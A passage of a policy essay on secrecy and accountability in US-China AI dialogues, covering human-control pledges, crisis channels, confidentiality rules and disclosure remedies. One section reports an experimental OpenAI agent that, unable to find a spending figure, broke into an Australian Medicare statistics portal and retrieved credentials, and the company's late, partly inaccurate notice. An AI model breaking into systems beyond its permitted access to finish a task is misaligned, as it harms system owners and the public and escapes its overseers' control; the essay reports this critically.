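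These are three different commitments. Suppose a commander approves an operation at dawn and 200 drones then choose their own targets until noon. This satisfies the last commitment, because a person launched the operation. It breaks the first, which would require a person to take part in choosing each target. Whether it breaks the second depends on whether a single strike is a "major action". Centrum.cz raises the same question. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

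VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained the understanding. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's sentence about keeping AI under human control could cover armies but does not mention them. Beijing could later deny Bessent's version without contradicting anything it had published. Bessent presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which gave him a reason to make it sound firm.

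Even if Xi said exactly what Bessent reported, an American general would learn very little from it about the Chinese armed forces. As with the nuclear pledge, an insincere government could make the same promise, because someone who only pressed a button at the start could count as "involved". The promise also describes no behaviour that the general could watch for. War on the Rocks argues that measures without enforcement can still help, because a rival's departure from expected behaviour serves as an early warning. But this works only if both sides have agreed on what to expect.

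The understanding may be modestly useful inside each government, because an official who wants to work on military AI with the other side can now cite the president, and officials can settle the definitions later. Until they do, each military could believe it was keeping the promise while accusing the other of breaking it. The 1962 quarrel over how many inspections the Americans had offered began with a similar spoken remark.

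Writing the understanding down would have settled what each side had promised, though it would not have made those promises verifiable. Beijing is willing to make written statements about military AI. Later in November it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands that supports international governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. China conceded little in that statement, since the Netherlands is not a military rival and the text concerns rules that do not yet exist.

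Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so they can decide and act faster than their opponents. He thinks that in wartime, commanders without clear limits could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A person would still be involved, but would have only seconds to decide and no independent information. He also says experts have too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or worsen a war. The Brookings and Tsinghua war games produced some that the officials could start with.

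### What each side hopes to gain

Some former American officials value the talks mainly for what they reveal about China. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July that talking is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going". *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) also quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her first point is sound. The Geneva meeting was unproductive, but it still showed what the Chinese side cared about. Her remark about exploiting vulnerabilities, however, gives Chinese officials a strong reason to send people who know nothing sensitive.

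Chinese experts wrote about the talks with cautious optimism around the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping agreement unrealistic but recommended narrow work, including channels for reporting AI incidents, because a malfunction could look like a deliberate attack. The governments adopted the idea four months later. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also supported incident reporting and exchanges on testing methods, provided they were mutual. She wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone. Chinese scholars risk nothing by praising a president's summit, so the conditions are more informative than the optimism. Cai's demand for reciprocity would also be hard to meet if American companies had to report most of the incidents because they keep better records.

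Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. He thinks the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thinks a dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Elsewhere he has argued that Washington should tighten its export controls while pursuing agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's own.

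MacCarthy and Schonander propose something less ambitious, in which specialists from both governments would meet regularly to compare methods of testing models and reducing risks, and neither side would make its own precautions depend on the other's. In July they thought that even Triolo's idea of a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for at that stage. Two months later the governments announced the outline of a crisis channel, though without the red lines. They seem to have found a channel easier to agree on than regular meetings of specialists, perhaps because it doesn't commit either side to reveal anything until it is used.

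War on the Rocks treats the channel as a confidence-building measure with no means of verification or enforcement. Governments can agree to such measures while competing hard, but can also easily drop them. In 2023, for example, Russia announced it would stop sharing the military information it had promised other European states under the Vienna Document. The US-China trade truce, under which He and Bessent have been negotiating, expires in January 2027. If the truce fails, the channel may disappear before anyone has used it.

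## Where secrecy leaves participants unanswerable

David Stasavage, a political scientist, argued in *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004) that negotiators have a reason to posture when the people they represent can watch them. A delegate who takes a hard line looks loyal to people at home, even if doing so prevents an agreement those people would have liked.

Suppose a moderate proposal is worth 6 to a delegate's country if the rival accepts it, and the chance of acceptance is 80%. A tough proposal is worth 10, but its chance of acceptance is only 30%. The moderate proposal is better for the country, with an average value of 4.8 against 3. But if looking tough in public is worth another 2 to the delegate, whether or not the talks succeed, the tough proposal becomes the delegate's better choice, at 5 against 4.8, and the chance of agreement falls from 80% to 30%.

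*Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Some negotiators are better than others at judging what the other side wants, but their employers cannot be sure which ones. When employers can watch the bargaining, the less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to appear skilled. The title reverses President Woodrow Wilson's 1918 call for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at", although Wilson settled much of the Treaty of Versailles in private the following year.

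Stasavage accepts that openness can make it easier to hold officials to account. Suppose the delegate also has a private sponsor who wants a weak deal. The deal is worth only 2 to the country, but the sponsor would reward the delegate with a further 4 for getting it. If the rival would accept the weak deal 95% of the time, the delegate expects 5.7 from it (95% of 6) and chooses it behind closed doors. The country gets 1.9 on average instead of 4.8, and people at home see only that the talks succeeded.

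Participants in expert dialogues don't usually negotiate, but they also have audiences. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) recommend the Chatham House Rule in *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organisers. They expect people to speak more freely under the rule, and a good proposal to attract less controversy if nobody knows who made it. Participants may also need protection at home. Several people associated with Pugwash lost influence because they had met the other side, and President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash for fear of political attacks.

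The guide concedes that confidentiality "may reduce accountability in significant and harmful ways", but its authors expect it to do more good than harm in the meetings they have in mind. Their view is an informed guess based on three earlier examples of scientists meeting across borders or to discuss a risky technology, handbooks on track two, and their own reasoning. They had little experience of AI safety dialogues.

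### What organisers can hide

An organiser can keep five different things secret, and each choice makes it harder for different people to object.

| What is secret | Whom this protects | Who loses the power to object |
|---|---|---|
| Who said what | A speaker who departs from the official line | The speaker's employer and government, and anyone the speaker misrepresented |
| Who attended | People whose careers would suffer | Experts left out, and critics who would question a participant's interests |
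| Who paid | The funder | The public, and participants who would have refused the money |
| That the meeting happened | Everyone in the room | Everyone outside it, including legislators and allies |
| What the parties agreed | Leaders who made concessions | Anyone who has to live with the result |

Guest and colleagues are unsure about hiding who attended, because it makes attendance safer but denies participants credit for taking part. When Paul Berg organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the hazards of recombinant DNA, he invited journalists. He believed this stopped people from seeing the event as a secretive meeting that produced "some conclusion that everybody had to live with". The US National Institutes of Health adopted the scientists' recommendations. But Berg's guests were not meeting a military rival, so they had less to fear from publicity.

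Hiding who paid has the weakest justification, since participants can speak frankly even when the funder is named. Guest and colleagues note that Pugwash lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom many Americans considered biased towards communism. Although this hurt Pugwash, its critics knew who the funder was and could object on that basis.

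A secret agreement can do more damage than a secret conversation. Malis and Smith (2021) model a foreign power that grants a political leader a visit in return for a concession. The visit makes the leader look stronger to a domestic challenger. If the challenger could watch the bargaining, the leader would do better to avoid the exchange. When the bargaining is secret, the exchange becomes possible, and in the model it always benefits the foreign power.

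### Companies and private experts

Officials have to consult AI companies because the companies know more about their models than anyone else. In a private meeting, though, a company can present its commercial interest as technical advice, with nobody there to contradict it. In 2001, for example, a US energy policy task force led by Vice-President Dick Cheney met energy company representatives privately and refused to say whom it had consulted. Congress's investigative office sued for the names, but a federal judge dismissed the case in 2002.

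The Chatham House Rule can hide from officials where a suggestion came from. Suppose a company employee proposes a reporting requirement that would burden smaller competitors, and a professor who was in the room later recommends it to a minister. The minister may take it for independent advice, and the professor cannot correct this without breaking the rule. Defenders of such meetings reply that a company can only make suggestions and that officials can ask others before deciding, which is convincing if the officials know the source of a suggestion. When the companies went to Geneva in 2023, governments at least knew about the meetings, but smaller developers had no chance to object.

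A foreign government may also mistake a private expert for an envoy, as Khrushchev may have done with Wiesner in 1962. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids unauthorised American citizens from dealing with a foreign government to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. The penalty is up to three years in prison. Congress passed the act after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to ease a naval conflict with France.

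Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under the Logan Act, against a Kentucky farmer in 1803 over a newspaper article and against a merchant in 1852 over a letter to Mexico's president. No one has ever been convicted. In 1964 a federal judge doubted that the act was constitutional because it was so vague. Politicians now use it mainly to accuse opponents. In 2019 President Trump said that John Kerry, a former secretary of state, should be prosecuted for his contacts with Iranian officials, but prosecutors never charged Kerry.

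Read literally, the act could apply to an American scholar who urges a Chinese official to drop a policy that Washington opposes. In practice, it does little to stop experts from overstating their authority, but it gives cautious ones another reason to keep their meetings secret.

Experts can answer that they speak only for themselves. Guest and colleagues advise facilitators to make this clear, to keep the discussion on AI and to ensure that participants understand how little influence some of the others have. The claim is harder to believe from people who have just attended a briefing at the Pentagon, as the Americans did before travelling to Thailand in 2024. Guest and colleagues also expect Chinese participants to have closer ties to their government on average, so the claim would mean different things on the two sides.

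### Legislatures and other countries

Neither the Turkish government nor Congress knew about Robert Kennedy's 1962 promise to the Soviet ambassador concerning missiles in Turkey. Early in 1963 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, assured a congressional committee that there had been no deal. The secret channel helped to end the crisis, but for years many Americans wrongly believed that President Kennedy had prevailed simply by standing firm.

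Kennedy's defenders can justify about six months of silence, on the grounds that publicity might have wrecked the offer and that disclosure could still have endangered the bargain until the missiles left Turkey in April 1963. Those reasons do not justify misleading Congress after that.

Private bargaining can also harm countries that have no part in it. The World Trade Organization requires governments in a dispute to consult privately before they ask for a ruling. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy* uses product-level trade flows from disputes since 1995 to argue that this privacy lets the disputing governments strike deals at other countries' expense. In an experiment reported in *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman similarly found that subjects competing for favours from whoever held power used private messages to arrange back-room deals. When the experimenters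 made all messages public, the subjects competed less and shared the money more equally.

The US-China incident channel could have the same weakness. Washington and Beijing may decide what counts as a serious incident without asking the countries where their companies' agents do damage. The two governments could tell other countries what they had agreed without giving them a seat in the talks. Adding participants could make agreement harder. It could also tilt the talks toward the United States, since by one count that Guest and colleagues cite, India is the only one of the ten leading producers of AI research, apart from the United States and China, that is not a clear American ally.

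### Successes that nobody can check

Roughly a dozen unofficial AI dialogues have brought Chinese and Western experts together since 2023. Suppose each dialogue produces five proposals, and governments adopt one in ten such proposals for unrelated reasons. Each dialogue then has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of having at least one proposal adopted. The organizers of about five of the dozen could therefore claim a success without having influenced anyone.

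If the memos and the conversations with ministers stay secret, outsiders cannot tell these coincidences from real influence. The anonymous participant who credited track two with putting AI on the agenda of the 2023 summit may be right, but nobody can question them about it. Organisers can reply that influence depends on deniability, because a Chinese official will not want to advertise that an idea came from Americans. That is a good reason to keep an idea's origin secret, but organisers who rely on it should not also claim credit for the idea.

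### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

Information can also fail to reach the party it most concerns. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model, running without the full safeguards of the company's public products, was asked to find out how much the Australian state of Victoria spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. When it could not find the figure, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. The table follows the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), with the September meeting added from HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*.

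| Date in Australia | Event | Who knew about the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | Apparently nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | OpenAI staff |
| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles | OpenAI staff, but not Marles |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | No change, because nobody reads the email that day |
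| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw | The agency's security staff |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | Senior officials |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | The public |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training runs after the attack on Hugging Face. It waited about a month before emailing five paragraphs to an address for public tip-offs. According to Qubit's *„Üdv, az OpenAI biztonsági csapata* (2026), the agency checked that inbox, which got a lot of spam, once a day. The email was signed only "OpenAI Security Team".

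The email also stated that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, such as passwords. The company's later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but the agency's first information about whether to change its passwords was wrong.

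Nothing in these reports suggests that OpenAI planned to hide the breach permanently. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that staff had been "thinking about this as a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A technical warning in August would still have been more useful, because the agency could have closed the hole a month earlier. If Altman knew about the breach when he met the deputy prime minister on 1 September, he could also have disclosed it then.

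The delay left Australian officials guessing at OpenAI's motives. In KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), Prime Minister Albanese said he assumed the agent was interested in medicine spending for commercial reasons. Four days later, OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that this had been one of many research questions it used to train the model. Albanese may therefore have been wrong about the company's intentions, even after he had spoken to Altman and his officials had attended a technical briefing.

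Albanese said that day that he was extremely concerned about the breach, that the company had taken "way too long" to report it, and that the way it did so was unacceptable. A phone call to Australia's cyber security agency in mid-August would have prevented the last two complaints. The call could have been confidential, giving the agency time to repair the portal before anyone announced the flaw.

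Such a call would not have prevented all the anger. An American company's agent had broken into a government system. In August, before the breach became public, a survey had found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and only 17% as an opportunity. Relations with the government also recovered quickly, and by 29 September Albanese was describing OpenAI as constructive and open. The public had less reason to be reassured. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear at the October hearing, so members of parliament had to question Kwon instead.

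Kwon told them OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information", and he supported compulsory reporting. By then the company had reported another intrusion to the government of New South Wales within 48 hours. On 10 November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations, including one to consider a reporting duty with a deadline. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review created no such duty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties, which would give them less reason to stay silent while lawyers work out who is to blame.

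The government was not especially open either. Its agencies took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and its staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The public knows this because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it on 23 November. The government also withheld its review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether the 18 recommendations address what went wrong.

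### What each remedy costs in candour

People who lose their privacy in a formal meeting may move the conversation elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which examines three decades of meetings in the Council of the European Union, argues that opening formal sessions to the public gives negotiators a reason to move sensitive subjects to informal breaks. If an expert dialogue were opened to reporters, participants would probably save their frank discussion for dinner. It is less disruptive to keep the conversation private and disclose the circumstances around it.

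Publishing the names of a dialogue's funders barely reduces candour. It may put off some donors, but a dialogue that relies on a donor who wants to stay hidden already has a problem.

Publishing participants' names is riskier, and some participants have more to lose than others. A retired American general may enjoy the publicity, while an engineer at a Chinese company could lose permission to travel. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only some participants and saying openly that the list is partial. But company staff and serving officials, whose interests critics most need to know, are probably the most likely to stay off it. Organisers could instead publish how many people came from companies, universities and governments. This protects most participants, but not someone who is the only person from a company such as DeepSeek.

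A readout can be useful even if it doesn't name participants. Guest and colleagues hope that it would show people in each country that experts in the other share their concerns, which would weaken the argument that the rival would never reciprocate. But if participants must agree on every word, they will start negotiating the text during the dialogue. An organiser could avoid some of this by writing a short account of the subjects and the main disagreements, then letting participants correct factual errors.

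Governments can brief a few legislators who are allowed to see secrets when a back channel is official. American presidents may limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. A similar briefing on the Turkish missiles would have made it harder to mislead Congress, but it might not have given the legislators much power. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate a secret surveillance programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or outside experts. Legislators briefed on a closed exchange on AI would need technical advisers with the same access. The arrangement would also be one-sided, because China's legislature does not check its government in this way. Chinese participants would know that their words might reach Congress and would probably say less.

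Releasing records after a fixed delay does less harm, provided the delay suits the subject. Lederberg's notes and the academy's "privileged" summary eventually became public, so readers can now see that the Soviet doctors contradicted themselves about Sverdlovsk. American law generally requires the State Department to publish its main diplomatic record within 30 years, which is far too late for anyone making decisions about AI. After five years, a memo on testing methods would reveal few technical secrets, but Beijing could still punish a scholar for a remark in it. Organisers could release the memos then and withhold the speakers' names for much longer.

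They could also publish a cryptographic hash of each memo on the day of the meeting. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It reveals nothing useful about a long memo, but once the memo is released, anyone can use the hash to check that the text hasn't been altered. This would show that an idea came up at the meeting before governments adopted it, though not that they got it from the meeting.

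An independent reviewer could look into that sooner by reading the memos and asking officials what they had seen, much as METR read the passages that Anthropic withheld from its risk reports. Participants would speak more candidly if one trusted reader saw the records than if they were published, but a reviewer chosen and paid by the organisers would have reasons to judge them favourably. In a US-China dialogue, each side could appoint its own reviewer. Both reviewers would need to be free to publish their conclusions, including a finding that the dialogue had achieved nothing.
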